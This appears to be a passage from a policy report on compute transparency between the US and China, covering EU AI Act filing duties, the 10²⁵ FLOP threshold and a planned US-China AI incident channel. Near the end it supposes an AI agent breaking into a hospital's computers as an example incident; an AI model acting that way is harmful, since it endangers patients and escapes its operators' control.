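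The federal government therefore can't easily promise China a list of large American training runs unless the companies volunteer the information or Congress passes a law. Exchanging national totals would be easier. China already publishes one. The United States doesn't, but American companies announce so many of their chip purchases that an official figure would reveal little. The two governments would have to agree on the date, the arithmetic format and whether to count chips abroad. Otherwise they could repeat the confusion that followed China's change of unit in 2025.

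The European Union's AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, which already include some Chinese developers, to document how much compute they used for training and how long it took. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, and the Act protects confidential business information. This is the closest existing arrangement to confidential filing with a third party.

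Open-source models are exempt from this documentation duty unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. V4-Pro's pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 3% below that threshold. Post-training could easily push it over, because the Act counts cumulative training compute and DeepSeek's R1 needed about 5% as many GPU-hours as the V3 model it was built on. LongCat-2.0's pre-training alone slightly exceeds the threshold.

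The documentation could let officials estimate how much hardware a developer used, as well as giving them the training total. If DeepSeek told the AI Office that V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP had taken 75 days, officials who assumed 35% utilisation could work out that it had used the equivalent of about 4,300 H100s. They could not tell from those figures whether the chips were H800s or Blackwells.

It is not public whether any Chinese developer has given the AI Office such figures. A developer that used restricted chips might worry that European officials would share the information with American officials. The EU also receives this information as a regulator, so Washington and Beijing learn nothing about each other from the filings.

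### Compute and the US–China dialogue

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular AI talks, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Neither government has publicly said that the AI talks cover compute declarations.

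The published agenda for the US-China talks is about safety. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times) reports that before the November round, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command. After Xi and Trump met on 19 November, the Chinese account reported that Xi had called for cooperation against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

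Relations were less friendly on chips, and the US had announced its new rule on remote access to them three days before the meeting. Trump did not mention chips in his opening remarks, and the White House had not yet published its own account of the meeting when HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* appeared. The leaders or their officials may have discussed compute in private.

The incident channel could still lead the two governments to exchange some information about compute. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, for example, the other side would probably ask which data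 centre it was running in and whether anyone had shut it down. An answer would disclose a little about one site, when both governments had a reason to want the facts.

Even a working channel may go unused. Shoker and colleagues recall that in February 2023 the Chinese military refused a call from the US defence secretary about a Chinese balloon over the United States. Triolo thinks the AI channel's lifespan will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".
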